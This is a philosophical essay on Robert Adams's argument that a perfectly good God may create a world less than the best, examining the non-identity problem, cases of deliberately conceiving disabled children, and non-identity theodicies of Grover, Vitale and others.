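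Most of our agent-relative reasons come from families, friendships and promises, all of which involve people who already exist. Personal projects may be an exception, since a composer can be devoted to a symphony before she has written a note of it. Tucker mentions a view he finds in Frances Kamm's work, that we may pursue our own projects even when this does not bring about the most good. Creating and loving Cy and Di might be such a project for God, and it would not require them to exist beforehand.

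This is probably the best human comparison for Adams, though an imperfect one. One reason to let people pursue their own projects is that someone who always had to do the most good would have hardly any life of her own. God would not be in that position if he had to make the best world. He would have to give up Cy and Di, but he could still create and love Ann and Bo.

It is also unclear whether a permission would be enough. Tucker says he knows of nobody who thinks that favouring people because of a special connection is moral but less than perfectly moral, and he notes that many philosophers think we have a duty to favour those close to us. A father who did no more for his daughter than for a stranger's child would be a worse father. But his daughter has a claim on him, so he would be failing her. Adams denies that Cy and Di have any claim on God to create them, so God would not be failing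 them by making the best world. Kraay doubts that a merely permissible choice is good enough for God. He is discussing the case in which there is no best world, but the same doubt applies here.

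## Whether someone can be wronged by being created

In discussion, people more than once objected to Adams's argument with a story about parents who deliberately conceive a disabled child. He thought the objections based on this story were the most persuasive he had met, and he devoted the last two sections of his paper to them.

### The couple who take the drug

In Adams's version, Case (A), a couple take a drug that damages the genes and chromosomes in their reproductive cells, so that their child will have a severe intellectual disability. They have become so interested in children with such disabilities that they long to love and bring up one of their own, and for some reason they cannot adopt. They devote themselves completely to the child and have enough money to ensure that nobody else ever has to pay for the child's care. The child has some pains and frustrations and cannot enjoy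 many intellectual, artistic and social pleasures, but is happy on the whole.

The couple are much like Adams's gracious creator, since they want to love a child and don't mind that they could have had a more capable one. Yet nearly everyone, including Adams, thinks they have done something wrong. If we condemn them, it seems we should also condemn a God who makes X, where Cy and Di have 70 each, when he could have made the best world.

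One objection is that the couple have wronged their child, so God could wrong his creatures in the same way. Adams replies with his test for a single creature, which says that creating it does not wrong it if two conditions hold. He numbers them (4) and (5) to keep them apart from the three characteristics of his lesser world:

- (4) The creature has a life worth living.
- (5) Anyone created in better or happier circumstances would have been someone else.

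The child is happy and so meets condition (4). The child also seems to meet condition (5), because the disability comes from the child's genes. Any child the couple could have had without it would have had different genes and so, Adams thinks, would have been a different person. He contrasts this with a pregnant woman who takes a drug that damages the fetus. Here he is inclined to think that the same child could have been born unharmed, in which case it is more reasonable to say that she wronged the child.

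Adams suggests we confuse the two cases because we are careless about identity. People ask what their lives would have been like if they had been born in the Middle Ages, without asking whether anyone born then could have been them. He considers two other reasons for thinking the couple wronged their child. Perhaps real parents could never be confident that such a child would be happy, or perhaps a few changes to the chromosomes are not enough to make a different person. Adams does not rely on either doubt to defend his argument, because he thinks Case (A), or something very like it, would satisfy both conditions.

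### Why the couple's wrongdoing does not establish (P)

The other objection starts from Adams's concession that the couple did wrong even if they did not wrong the child. The obvious explanation of why they did wrong is (Q), the principle that it is wrong to knowingly create a less excellent being than one could have. But (Q) implies (P). Adams notes that anyone who applied (Q) to human beings would add "other things being equal", but he leaves this out because it would presumably not excuse someone deciding which world to create.

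Adams offers two counterexamples to (Q). In Case (B), a man breeds goldfish when he could equally well have bred more excellent animals, such as dogs or pigs, and nobody thinks he has done wrong. In Case (C), a couple could take a drug before conception that would give them a child with vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. They decline it and have an ordinary child. Adams expects some disagreement about this case, but he does not think the couple have done anything wrong or must have any weakness of character. He is surely right that they would not attract the almost universal disapproval that the couple in Case (A) would.

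The goldfish case shows that (Q) is false as it stands, but it does not help much with God's choice. The breeder adds a few fish to a world that already has plenty of dogs, whereas God decides everything the world will contain. Case (C) is closer, because the parents have one child instead of another. But the parents may doubt that they could bring up a child who would outgrow them intellectually by the age of five, or fear that the child would be lonely. Such worries could excuse the parents, but God would not have them about Ann and Bo.

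Adams thinks we condemn the couple in Case (A) because of a narrower principle, (R), under which it is wrong for human beings to knowingly and voluntarily cause the procreation of a child of human parents if the child's mental or physical capacities would fall notably short of what is normal for human beings. (R) does not apply to goldfish, and it allows parents to decline the drug in Case (C). It also applies only to human agents, so it has no bearing on what God may create.

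Such a specific rule may look arbitrary without an explanation, and Adams sketches one from Jewish and Christian ethics. God graciously chose to have human beings among his creatures, and he has intentions for human life that extend to any children we have. Some of these intentions depend on us, and our children belong to God far more fundamentally than to us. We therefore have no right to produce just any kind of being whose life would be pleasant. His example is a being with very low intelligence and a highly developed capacity to enjoy tastes and smells. If we interfere with our children's genes at all, we should do so only in ways likely to help them enter more fully into God's purposes.

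On this account the couple have failed in a duty to God, so they can have done wrong without wronging their child. It also explains why God may do what the couple may not, since, as Vitale points out, God has no creator whose purposes he must respect.

### Whether (R) can stand without theology

A reader who does not believe in God needs another explanation of (R). It must imply that the couple in Case (A) act wrongly, but not that the parents in Case (C) or a God who makes X do.

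Gale thinks Adams overlooked a simpler reply that does not depend on God's purposes. An omnipotent creator can guarantee that his imperfect creatures will have worthwhile lives, but human parents, with their limited power, cannot guarantee this for a disabled child. Gale thinks parents who could would live in a world so unlike ours that our ordinary moral rules would not apply.

This identifies a real difference between God and the couple, but it does not explain (R) very well. No parents can guarantee that their child will have a worthwhile life, and the risk is not necessarily greater for a child with an intellectual disability, since Vitale says that children with Down syndrome arguably suffer no more on average than other children. Most people would still object to parents who set out to conceive a child with Down syndrome.

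Gale thought that Donald Turner's variant, in which parents deliberately conceive a child with a defective moral character, was much harder to answer. If the child grows up to be a cruel man, God could still give him a worthwhile life, perhaps by reforming him after death, but that would not undo what he did to other people. (R) does not cover this case, because it concerns only mental and physical capacity. Adams's theological explanation does, since cruel people are poorly placed to enter into God's purposes. A secular explanation could appeal to the man's victims, most of whom would have existed and been better off if his parents had had a different child. In an Adams world, by contrast, nobody would have been happier if God had created other people instead.

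Vitale suggests that we distrust the motives of parents who choose to have a child with a congenital condition. They may want fame, or the chance to play the hero, and so be using the child as a means. Adams says that his couple want to love their child, but they wanted a child with this disability because the disability interested them, which might still make us uneasy. Parents who set their hearts on having a concert pianist may make us uneasy for the same reason. An objection to treating children this way would not count against God if he wanted Cy and Di for their own sakes. But it is not really a defence of (R), which condemns the couple whatever their motives.

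Parents may also owe any child they have a decent start in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Bonnie Steinbock's view that we may wrong a child whose life falls below a "decent minimum". A life meets this standard if it can reasonably be expected to contain the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. God could easily meet the standard in X. But the child in Case (A) seems to have all of these goods to some degree, so on this view the couple may not have wronged the child either.

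(R) also seems too strict. If every child a woman could conceive would be deaf, (R), as Adams words it, appears to forbid her to have children at all. He would presumably allow for other considerations, as he does with (Q), but we would then need to know how strong the reason behind (R) is.

People who care about disability may object to (R) because it counts a departure from what is normal as a deficiency, when much of the disadvantage that disabled people face comes from how others treat them. They could say that the couple in Case (A) did nothing wrong in having a child with a disability, although they may have been reckless to take a dangerous drug. If so, Case (A) is no longer a counterexample to Adams's argument, and he does not need (R) to answer it. Severe intellectual disability is a harder case for this view than deafness, because it would limit what a person could do even in a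 very accommodating society.

Adams's theology also contains a tension. He says that a gracious God loves people without worrying whether others would be more excellent, but he explains (R) by saying that some children would be less able to enter fully into God's purposes. A believer might ask why a happy child who loves and is loved has not already entered fully into those purposes. Adams admits that his sketch is very incomplete. He could reply that God's love for a child does not entitle us to cause the child's disability, just as God's love for the poor does not entitle us to make people poor.

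### The non-identity problem

Philosophers now treat cases like (A) as examples of the non-identity problem. The problem arises when an act seems wrong because of what it does to certain people, even though those people have lives worth living and would not have existed without the act. Vitale lists Adams's work among the early discussions, along with Thomas Schwartz's *Obligations to Posterity* (1978) and Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982).

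According to Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Schwartz denied that a teenager who decides to have a baby has any reason to wait for the child's sake. He thought that, unless there was more to the story, her only reason to wait was to spare herself the burdens of very young motherhood. Harman thinks this leaves out the main reason, which is what happens to the child.

Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and give it at birth to a rich man as a slave, for $50,000. The child's life is hard but still worth living. If they had refused the money and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. So the contract seems to leave the child no worse off, yet Kavka calls what they did "outrageous". Adams's two conditions apply to this child as much as to the child in Case (A), but it is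 much harder to believe that the parents did not wrong a child they sold into slavery.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, named the problem and made it widely known. He began by arguing that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed, which is a weaker claim than that you could not have existed. The weaker claim is enough for human choices, because we cannot arrange for you to be born later from a different egg and sperm. But an omnipotent God can bring about anything possible, so to apply condition (5) to God, Adams needs the stronger claim that nobody better off could have been the same individual.

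Parfit imagines two medical programmes, only one of which we can afford. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat those who have it. The second would test women who are planning to conceive for a different condition, which would disable any child they conceived now. This condition is untreatable but always disappears within two months, so doctors would advise women who have it to wait. With either programme, a thousand fewer disabled children would be born each year. The first would benefit children who would otherwise have been born disabled. The second would not benefit any such child, because the women who waited would have different children.

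Parfit thought that the two programmes were equally worthwhile. If he is right, our reason to prevent a bad outcome can be just as strong when the outcome is worse for nobody. Woollard explains in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* that Parfit argued for replacing principles about effects on particular people with an impersonal principle of beneficence. Roughly, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. Parfit also called this principle Q, so we can call it the same-number principle to distinguish it from Adams's (Q).

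The best world and X each contain two people, so Parfit's same-number principle applies to them and implies that X is worse. Adams already accepts that X is less excellent, but the principle also seems to give God a reason not to make X that does not depend on anyone's being wronged or on a flaw in God's character. Adams thought that, once we set utilitarianism aside, there were only those two kinds of reason for (P). But we can accept the principle without being utilitarians, because it leaves room for rights and promises and does not cover cases where the numbers differ. The goldfish case does not count against it either, since the principle is about people. And if the two programmes are equally worthwhile, Adams cannot say that God's reason to avoid X is any weaker because X wrongs nobody.

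Adams can reply that a perfectly good agent need not always avoid the outcome that is worse according to the same-number principle. He might also question whether the medical programmes support such a general principle. Both programmes are meant to reduce the number of children born with disabilities, so we may value them equally because we accept something like (R), rather than because we think it better for happier people to exist. To test this, we need a choice between two groups of people who would all have good lives.

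Harman discusses a case she calls Super-Conservation. In this case, our present policies will give future generations a high level of well-being, and our own is rising. A stricter policy would make ours rise a little more slowly, but the people who lived later would be vastly better off. They would also be different people from those who would exist under our present policies. Parfit thought that we ought to adopt the stricter policy in a similar case. Harman thinks adopting it would be very nice of us, but not obligatory. She compares us to poor children who could each give up an ice cream so that fifty happy, rich adults would have a massage every day for the rest of their lives.

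Super-Conservation supports Adams against the view that we must always create the happiest possible people. But Harman's comparison depends on the children being poorer than the adults and having to give something up, whereas God would be no worse off for making the best world. If the stricter policy required no sacrifice from us, it would be less clear that we could reject it without doing wrong.

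### Rights that creation itself might violate

Those who hold the same-number principle accept that the child in Case (A) has no complaint. Others disagree, and think we can wrong people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can violate someone's rights even when it does them no harm on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent has saved Smith's life but has still wronged him. Similarly, if everyone has a right not to be a slave, Kavka's couple violate their child's right even though the child would not otherwise have existed.

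If Woodward is right, conditions (4) and (5) are not enough to show that God has wronged nobody. A God who knowingly made a world where people would be slaves might wrong them, however good their lives were overall. But this does not support (P). Cy could not have had more than 70 in any possible world, and it is hard to think of a right that X would violate simply because Ann and Bo would have been happier. It might even be wrong for God to make the best world, if some of its people had to be slaves for the rest to flourish.

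*Wrongful Life* sets out a version of the argument based on birthrights. Suppose children have a right to something that you know a certain child would be unable to enjoy. If you have the child anyway, you violate that right, because you knowingly and avoidably put the child in a position where the right cannot be fulfilled. What this implies about Case (A) depends on whether children have a right to normal intellectual capacities or only to something more modest, such as care and education suited to them.

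Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive such rights. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient because she would presumably consent if she could, and perhaps a happy child would consent to having been born. Another objection is that the argument seems to condemn too many parents. An enslaved couple who cannot escape may know that any child they have will be enslaved too, but we would hardly say they act wrongly in having one. God could not offer their excuse, because he could free the whole family or create different people.

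Woodward also argued, in discussing the teenage mother, that we should not take on duties we know we will be unable to meet. An omnipotent creator could meet any duty to his creatures that it is possible to meet. So on this point Woodward's view, like Gale's, gives less reason to fault God than to fault human parents.

### Harm without consent

Seana Shiffrin's article *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) starts from the concept of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she imagines that a gold bar, dropped from the sky as a gift to you, hits you on the head. The gold may benefit you far more than the injury hurts you, but you have still been harmed. Harman describes another of Shiffrin's cases, in which a rescuer has to break someone's arm to save her life. The rescuer also harms her, but is permitted to because it prevents a greater harm.

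The difference between preventing a greater harm and providing a benefit matters if the person has not consented. We may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her life, but not to make her rich. Shiffrin thinks having a child is more like making someone rich, because a child who is never conceived is not suffering from anything. Parents expose their children to pain, loss and death without being able to ask them, in order to give them benefits they would not have missed. She does not conclude that having children is always wrong, but she thinks it is more morally troubling than we usually suppose.

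If Ann and Bo suffered at all, God would face the same difficulty even in making the best world. He could not say that he had rescued them from something worse. Adams's condition (4) allows any amount of suffering that leaves a life worth living on the whole, while Shiffrin would ask what justified each serious harm in it. A creator could avoid her objection by making creatures who never suffer, or by making none at all. He could do either in a lesser world, so her view does not support (P). It does give a reason to think that creatures may have a complaint even when their lives contain more good than bad.

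### Harman's least harmed child

Harman thinks an act harms you if it causes you pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if you would not have existed without it. The act need not leave you worse off than you would otherwise have been. On her view, a surgeon who cuts you open to take out your appendix harms you, but the operation may be permissible because you would suffer far worse without it.

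Harman argues that the benefits of a happy life do not justify the harms in it when an alternative would provide similar benefits without similar harms, and that we often have such an alternative. She imagines a woman, Tammy, who has a temporary condition that would make any child she conceived now deaf. If Tammy waited two months, she would have a different child, who could hear, but she conceives now. Either child would enjoy the benefits of life, so those benefits do not favour conceiving now, and avoiding the inconvenience of waiting does not justify the harm.

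Patty has the same condition as Tammy, but hers is permanent. She causes the same harm but has a stronger reason to conceive, because she could not otherwise have a child of her own. Parfit had argued that if Tammy's act is wrong because she could have had a different child, the harm to her actual child cannot be what makes it wrong. Harman replies that harm is never the whole explanation, because whether a harmful act is wrong always depends partly on what else the person could have done.

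She also considers the objection that people cannot have a complaint about something they do not regret. She describes a man who suffered terribly in a Nazi concentration camp but came out with a deeper understanding of life. He values this so much that he does not wish the Nazis had left him alone. His life has been better overall because of what they did, but they still wronged him. The example is a good answer to the idea that a worthwhile life always cancels a complaint, although the prisoner, unlike the child in Case (A), existed before anyone harmed him.

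Unlike Adams, Harman can say that the child in Case (A) has been wronged. She measures harm against a healthy state of body and mind, which includes the normal condition of the species. The couple could have had a child with the same sorts of benefits and without the disability. Her view therefore gives (R) much of the secular support it lacked, but it requires rejecting Adams's verdict about the child. On her view, Patty also need not have acted wrongly, though (R) seemed to imply that she did. But the disability-based objection applies to Harman's view too, because she assumes that being deaf is worse than being healthy, which many deaf people would deny.

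Harman holds that reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons to provide benefits. She concludes that parents have strong reasons to have the least seriously harmed child they can, but not to have the happiest or most perfect one. They need not do everything possible to avoid harm. A child who sees the world and gets hurt may be a better choice than one who lives a boring, sheltered life.

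If we apply this to God, he may make X as long as nobody there suffers serious harm. Cy and Di are less happy than Ann and Bo, but being less happy than someone else is not a harm. God's choice would be hard to justify if Cy and Di suffered from painful diseases and he could have made other people with similar benefits and no diseases. Adams could say that God wanted Cy and Di in particular, but Harman would ask whether that was a strong enough reason to harm them. This test is stricter than Adams's, and it would be hard for a world like ours to pass. But it tests how much a world's creatures suffer, so many worlds that fall short of the best could pass it.

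Hanser, in *Harming and Procreating*, asks whether accounts of this kind apply to parents. They may explain how a risky energy policy harms the people whom radiation later injures, since the policy causes the injuries. It is less clear that Tammy causes her child's deafness by conceiving while she has a condition she did not cause. Harman thinks Tammy does harm the child, because we can be responsible for acting in circumstances we did not create. Hanser's distinction is less help in defending God, because he also created the circumstances.

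### Where the disagreement stands

Philosophers had not agreed on a solution to the non-identity problem by 2026. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts the problem among the most challenging in population ethics and raises objections to every approach it discusses.

David Boonin accepts that acts such as signing Kavka's contract are not wrong, provided that the child's life is worth living and nobody else is worse off. He thinks we condemn them because we confuse them with ordinary cases, in which people with hard lives could have had better ones. If Boonin is right, Adams could drop his concession about Case (A) and would not need (R). David Heyd goes further. He thinks that creating a child cannot wrong it even if its life is not worth living, because we cannot compare such a life with never existing. On his view, condition (4) is unnecessary. But few people would want to defend God by saying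 that he could create someone to suffer endlessly without wronging that person.

In his last paper on the problem, *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) argued that existence itself can be a benefit. One outcome can then be better than another because it benefits people more, even if the people are different and nobody in the other outcome is worse off. So the best world is better than X partly because being created would benefit Ann and Bo more than it would benefit Cy and Di. Parfit thought this was only one of the principles we should accept. The principle concerns how much people gain, so it does not give Cy and Di a complaint.

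In recent work, some philosophers, including Caspar Hare (2007) and Joona Räsänen (2023), instead try to recover the idea that the child is worse off by appealing to descriptions. "The couple's child" refers to one person if Kavka's couple sign the contract and to another if they refuse. We can therefore say that signing makes things worse for the couple's child, just as we might say that a country's president is taller than ten years ago because the country has elected someone else.

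The same move would give defenders of (P) something that sounds like a complaint. If God makes X, "God's creatures" are worse off than they would have been in the best world, because in that world the phrase would have referred to Ann and Bo. But neither Cy nor Di has lost anything. Parfit had already objected that no familiar moral principle lets us conclude from a claim like this that the act was wrong. A concern that God's creatures should be as happy as possible, whoever they are, may be a reason to make the best world, but it is not a reason to think God has wronged Cy.

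## Whether actual people could have had better lives

Adams needs only one possible world, such as the invented world of Cy and Di, to show that creating a lesser world can wrong nobody. It is harder to show that God has not wronged any actual person. Actual people get cancer, lose their children and starve, and many would say that their lives could have gone better. In his 1979 paper, Adams argued that this complaint is weaker than it looks. He thought that most of the evils before our births cannot have injured us, that God is not unfair in letting other evils happen to us later, and that even an evil that made someone's life less happy may have shaped a life she now has reason to prefer.

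### The evils that came before us

Leibniz thought that each of us exists in only one possible world. If you complained that God should have given you more strength to resist temptation, he would have answered that the stronger person would not have been you. Adams points out that this view would give us a complete theodicy. If none of us could have existed without every evil that has ever happened, and our existence is good for us, then every evil benefits us all. But Adams finds the view quite implausible. You would surely have been the same person if you hadn't had a toothache last week.

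Leibniz also had an argument that does not depend on this view. He imagined people who are angry with God for not replacing Adam and Eve with better creatures after they sinned. He replied that without that sin, different people would have married, and the people complaining would never have been born. He compared them to a man who resents his noble father for marrying a woman of lower rank, forgetting that if his father had married someone else, he would have had a different son.

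Adams thinks Leibniz was right about this. Adams's own parents would probably never have met without the First World War. Grover says much the same of his maternal grandparents, and adds that his parents would very probably not have married if his paternal grandfather had not died young. The further back we go, the more of history's evils our existence depends on. Vitale compares this to the butterfly effect in weather forecasting, because even a slight change in how matter moves will eventually affect who conceives with whom, and when. Adams concludes that we would almost certainly never have existed without nearly the same evils that occurred in a large part of human history.

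So if your life is worth living, it is hard to say that the war injured you, or that God wronged you by permitting it. Adams does not deny that the war injured the soldiers who died in it. He extends the argument to the natural order, since no human being could have existed in a world where human beings had never faced disease, death and earthquakes. He says we can still ask why God does not protect us from these things during our own lifetimes.

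*What is the harm in harmful conception?* notes an awkward consequence of the argument for historical injustice. People who seek an apology or compensation for a wrong to their ancestors would almost certainly not exist without that wrong. By Adams's reasoning, the descendants of slaves cannot say that they would have been better off without slavery. But they may have a different complaint, because a slaveholder who never paid a man the wages he owed him may also have wronged the children who should have inherited the money. Someone may wrong us by failing to put right an earlier evil, even if that evil was necessary for our existence.

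### Whether God could have made us anyway

An omnipotent God might have created the same people without the evils. The first of Adams's three replies is that God's reasons for creating each of us presumably depend on his other plans, which would have been different without those evils. God would then have had no reason to create us in particular, so he has not wronged us by not creating us without the evils. This reply isn't enough by itself, because if God could have given us better lives without making anyone worse off, we are in the same position as Cy in W when God could have made X.

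Adams's second reply is that we could not have existed in a world whose earlier history was very different. Saul Kripke had suggested that nobody who came from a different egg and sperm could have been you. Adams adds that the identity of an egg or sperm presumably depends on the parent it came from, whose identity depends on an earlier egg and sperm, and so on. He finds it implausible that all these identities could have stayed the same if many evils, or important ones, had never happened.

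In *A Superior Non-Identity Theodicy*, Skrzypek distinguishes several versions of the claim that our origins are essential to us. One weak version is only that you could not have had different parents. A stronger one adds that you could not have come from a different egg or sperm, and a still stronger one adds that the egg and sperm could not have joined at another time or place or in another way. Skrzypek thinks that even if only a weaker version is true, you would almost certainly not have existed if your parents' lives had been different.

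But an omnipotent God need not be limited by what is almost certain in the ordinary course of events. He might have arranged for Adams's parents to meet at a dance, and for the same egg and sperm to join. Adams's point about ancestry makes this harder, because the same ancestors would have had to exist without the evils that brought them together. But even if you could not have existed without all your ancestors, your existence may not have depended on all their suffering. Suppose one of them spent her last years in pain, long after her children had left home. It is hard to see why you could not have existed if God had eased her pain and prevented any side effects on later births. Adams's argument is much more convincing about wars and migrations than about suffering of this kind.

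### Whether the same soul could have had another body

Several critics, including Michael Levine in 1996, have disputed Adams's claims about identity. Repetti (2016), in *If God Didn't Satisfice, We Could Still Exist*, argues that they conflict with Adams's own theology. He says Jews and Christians believe that each of us is essentially an immortal soul. On that view, who we are may not depend on which egg and sperm we came from, and Repetti concludes that God could have given us better bodies.

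Repetti considers the reply that a soul may suit only one kind of body, so that a goldfish's soul could not have been a dog's. He answers that human souls could still have had superior human bodies. To the further objection that each soul suits only one individual body, he replies that God did not have to make souls that way. God could have made "stem-souls", which, like stem cells, begin with no special character and acquire one only when they join a particular mind and body. The same stem-soul could have become an ordinary human being, an extraordinary one or a bat.

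This last answer shows less than Repetti needs, because if our souls are not stem-souls, God's ability to make stem-souls does not help us. Vitale accepts that if God can join any soul to any body, he could have created us with far less suffering, or with none. But he points out that people can believe in souls without believing that any soul can be joined to any body. Some think that a child's soul comes from the souls of its parents, and others that it emerges from the workings of the body. Hasker notes that Thomists, who follow Thomas Aquinas, think God creates each soul as the soul of one particular body.

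Repetti also has an argument for people who do not believe in souls. If a fetus is already a subject of experience when someone alters its genes, and remains one throughout, it is arguably the same being afterwards. He uses this to object to what Adams says about the couple who choose to have a disabled child. But Adams's couple take their drug before conceiving, so there is no earlier subject of experience who could have been born without the disability.

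Adams's third reply is meant to work even if we could have existed without most past evils. He doubts that such an existence would have been his in any way that mattered much to his self-interest.

### The self-interest relation

A fever left Helen Keller blind and deaf as an infant, and she was very unhappy until she learned sign language by touch when she was almost seven. She later learned to speak several languages, graduated from college and became famous. Adams supposes for the sake of argument that she would have been happier if the fever had spared her sight and hearing. But he thinks that hardly a day of that life would have been much like any day of her actual life, and that it would have contained few of the joys, struggles and achievements she cared about. He concludes that, for her, keeping her sight and hearing all along would have been much the same as not existing at all.

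Adams argues that reasonable self-concern is about more than being the same individual. We also care about our projects, our friendships and at least some of our history and character. He says that another life you could have had bears no "self-interest relation" to your actual life if it contains so little of what you care about that it should not matter to you that it could have been yours.

The strength of the relation depends on time in two ways. First, the earlier a possible life diverges from your actual one, the weaker the relation, at least for divergences before some point in adulthood. A life that diverged from Keller's at nineteen months bears no such relation to hers, but one that diverged when she was thirty would have to bear some.

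Second, the relation tends to weaken over time. Suppose a pianist injures her hand at twenty-five and has to give up performing. At the time, she has good reason to want the career she planned. Ten years later, she teaches music, has married another teacher and has a daughter. She may still think the other life would have been better but not want to exchange hers for it. Adams thinks she could be right both times, because what she has reason to prefer depends on the life she has had so far.

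Adams uses this to answer a problem about gratitude. A believer may accept that God has acted perfectly and still wish bitterly for a better life. Adams thinks her bitterness is inappropriate if her life is good and the life she wishes for bears a weak enough self-interest relation to it. Vitale quotes Hasker's similar point that if we are glad that we or the people we love exist, preferring another life might be almost as hard as preferring never to have lived.

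The relation is less useful for defending God's decision to let the evil happen. Suppose Keller's father had the medicine to cure her and knew that she would grow up to be glad of her life. We would still blame him for withholding the medicine, and Basinger's objection that God wronged the infant Keller is just as strong. Adams argues that God cannot have wronged someone by not giving her a better life if that life bears no self-interest relation to her actual life at any time when she could have considered the question. A baby can't consider the question, but this seems a poor reason to ignore her interests, since we do not usually think we may neglect babies because they have no opinion about their futures.

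Adams partly anticipates the difficulty. He says that a person's moral perfection generally depends on what was preferable before the person acted, but adds that God, who knows more about the future, may rightly love in advance what we can love only in retrospect. That may explain why God would be fond of the adult Keller, but not why his fondness should outweigh her years of misery before she learned to communicate.

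### Continuing a policy to which we owe our lives

The pianist existed before her injury, and at twenty-five she had good reason to want God to prevent it. Adams therefore needs another argument to cover evils like this one. It starts from his example of the people of 2140, who would not have existed if we had conserved fuel.

Adams infers that the people our choice could make worse off are mainly those alive now. In a note, he credits much of his understanding of this point to Derek Parfit's unpublished ideas. Adams thinks it can still be right to ask people alive now to make sacrifices for the sake of a distant future, even if nobody in that future would otherwise have been worse off. He therefore rejects the conclusion that we should do only what is best for people alive now.

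Adams then imagines a society whose present members would on average be better off if they let it die out gradually. Only a minority want children, and they will have enough to maintain the population only if everyone helps pay to raise the children. A man with no children might say it is unfair to tax him for this. But if the policy is several generations old, he would not have existed without it. If his life is worth living, he has on the whole benefited from the policy and from the similar burdens that earlier taxpayers bore. Adams takes this as a reason to think it is not unfair to ask him to do the same.

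Adams says that we have benefited in the same way from God's policy of permitting evils. Others suffered similar evils before us, and we would not have existed if God had always prevented such evils. So it hardly seems unfair that God does not abandon the policy when doing so would suit our generation.

Adams limits this argument to the complaint that God lets people suffer unequally from evils that do not benefit them or anyone else alive at the time. It would not work against a charge that God had broken a promise or judged someone unjustly. The policy must also serve a good end, and the benefit we received must be an instance of that end, not an accident. If an unfair travel ban happens to keep you off a plane that crashes, you can still complain about the ban even though it saved your life.

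Skrzypek objects that Adams fails to distinguish a policy from the suffering it allows. The pianist benefited from God's policy when she came into existence, years before her injury, so the injury cannot have produced the benefit. This is true, but it does not refute an argument about fairness, since it may be fair to ask the taxpayer for money even though his money does not produce his existence either.

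A more serious difficulty is that a tax is a small burden compared with a terrible illness. Suppose that a society maintained its population by forcing young women to marry. Each woman there would owe her existence to the forced marriages of her mother and grandmother. The practice would serve a good end, and her own life would be part of that good, but it would still be wrong to force her to marry. Adams could say that forced marriage violates her rights, and that his argument was not meant to answer that sort of complaint. But then we have to ask whether God violates people's rights, or is unkind to them, when he lets them suffer horribly. The fact that they owe their existence to similar suffering does not settle that question.

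### Grover's dilemma

Both the argument about past evils and the argument about fairness assume that our lives are worth living on the whole. Adams concedes that this is unlikely to be true of everyone unless at least some of us live after death. He makes an exception for people who bring something worse on themselves through free and commensurate fault. He thinks believers are entitled to appeal to an afterlife because it is already part of their faith. He also thinks they care about God's unlimited power largely because it makes miracles possible, above all resurrection and final salvation.

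Grover doubts the appeal succeeds. He asks whether ours is an Adams world, one in which every life is worth living and no creature would have been happier in any other world where it could have existed. He thinks our world probably meets the second condition. A world without war or disease would almost certainly not have contained us, and even if God could have put us there, our lives would have been too different to matter to us as our actual lives do. But he doubts that every life is worth living, because some people die young after lives of almost nothing but pain.

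An afterlife might make up for a miserable life, but only if it were very different from life on earth. Grover argues that this leads to a dilemma. If self-concern extends only to lives much like our present ones, an afterlife without frustration or sorrow is too different to redeem a miserable life, so our world contains lives that are not worth living. But if self-concern extends to such an afterlife, we can no longer say that a much better life on earth would have been too different to matter, so our world contains people who could have been happier.

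Adams has a partial answer, because a life that continues your own differs from one you might have had instead. A refugee who settles in a peaceful country may have a future quite unlike her past. She can still care about that future, because she will remember her past and take her friendships and hopes with her. If the afterlife is like this, she can look forward to it even though she has no reason to wish she had grown up somewhere else.

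That answer does not help much with a baby who dies after three days of pain. She has no projects or friendships to take into the afterlife. If she is happy there forever, her life as a whole will be worth living. But those three days will hardly shape her, and she could have had almost the same life without them. So she could have been happier in a life that was not too different, and the happiness condition fails.

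It also seems to fail for many adults. If a man is in agony for an hour before he dies, he would surely have been happier without that hour, and his life would otherwise have been almost the same. Adams himself says that once a person's life has begun, it could go in many different ways and still be that person's life. Our world is therefore probably not an Adams world, whether or not there is an afterlife. Adams does not say that it is. In 1972 he allowed that God might have good reasons for leaving someone less happy than they could have been, but we would need to know what the reason was for the hour of agony.

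Grover mentions some possible ways out of the dilemma. People might have made their own lives miserable through free choices, earthly suffering might help them grow into what they will be after death, or reincarnation might connect a miserable life with others before or after it. But each of these is itself an explanation of evil. Grover concludes that believers need such an explanation before they can say that ours is an Adams world, so they cannot use that claim as an independent part of their answer to the problem of evil.

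### Vitale's non-identity theodicy

Vitale uses Adams's ideas to construct a complete theodicy. Vitale argues that God is justified in allowing evil if three conditions hold:

1. The people who come to exist could not have existed without God's policy of allowing evil and suffering.
2. God offers each of them a life that is very good overall.
3. God creates and sustains the universe because he desires to love them.

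He thinks God has not wronged anyone if the first two conditions hold. The second requires God only to offer a great eternal life, which some people may refuse. The third is meant to show that God acts from grace and not from a vice such as cruelty.

According to most theodicies, suffering improves the lives of people who would have existed anyway, perhaps by helping them to become brave or wise. In *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God*, Vitale (2012) argues that such benefits cannot justify God in causing or permitting horrors. Following Marilyn McCord Adams, he defines a horror as an evil, such as torture, so terrible that it gives us reason to doubt that the lives of those who suffer or commit it can be a great good to them on the whole. In Vitale's own theodicy, the existence of the people themselves justifies God, rather than an improvement in anyone's life.

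This is a real difference when the horror took place before the person was born. But a woman tortured at thirty already exists when it happens, and the people who exist because of her torture will be other people. In her case, Vitale needs Adams's argument about fairness, and he says that nobody has a right to ask God to end the policy during their own lifetime. He is then left with the difficulty about the size of the burden.

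The theodicy has two versions. In the first, God wants particular people to exist, which requires him either to determine everything that happens or to have middle knowledge. Vitale thinks it is an advantage of this version that people who believe God determines everything can accept it. Richard Swinburne and Hasker both think it very hard to explain evil without appealing to free will.

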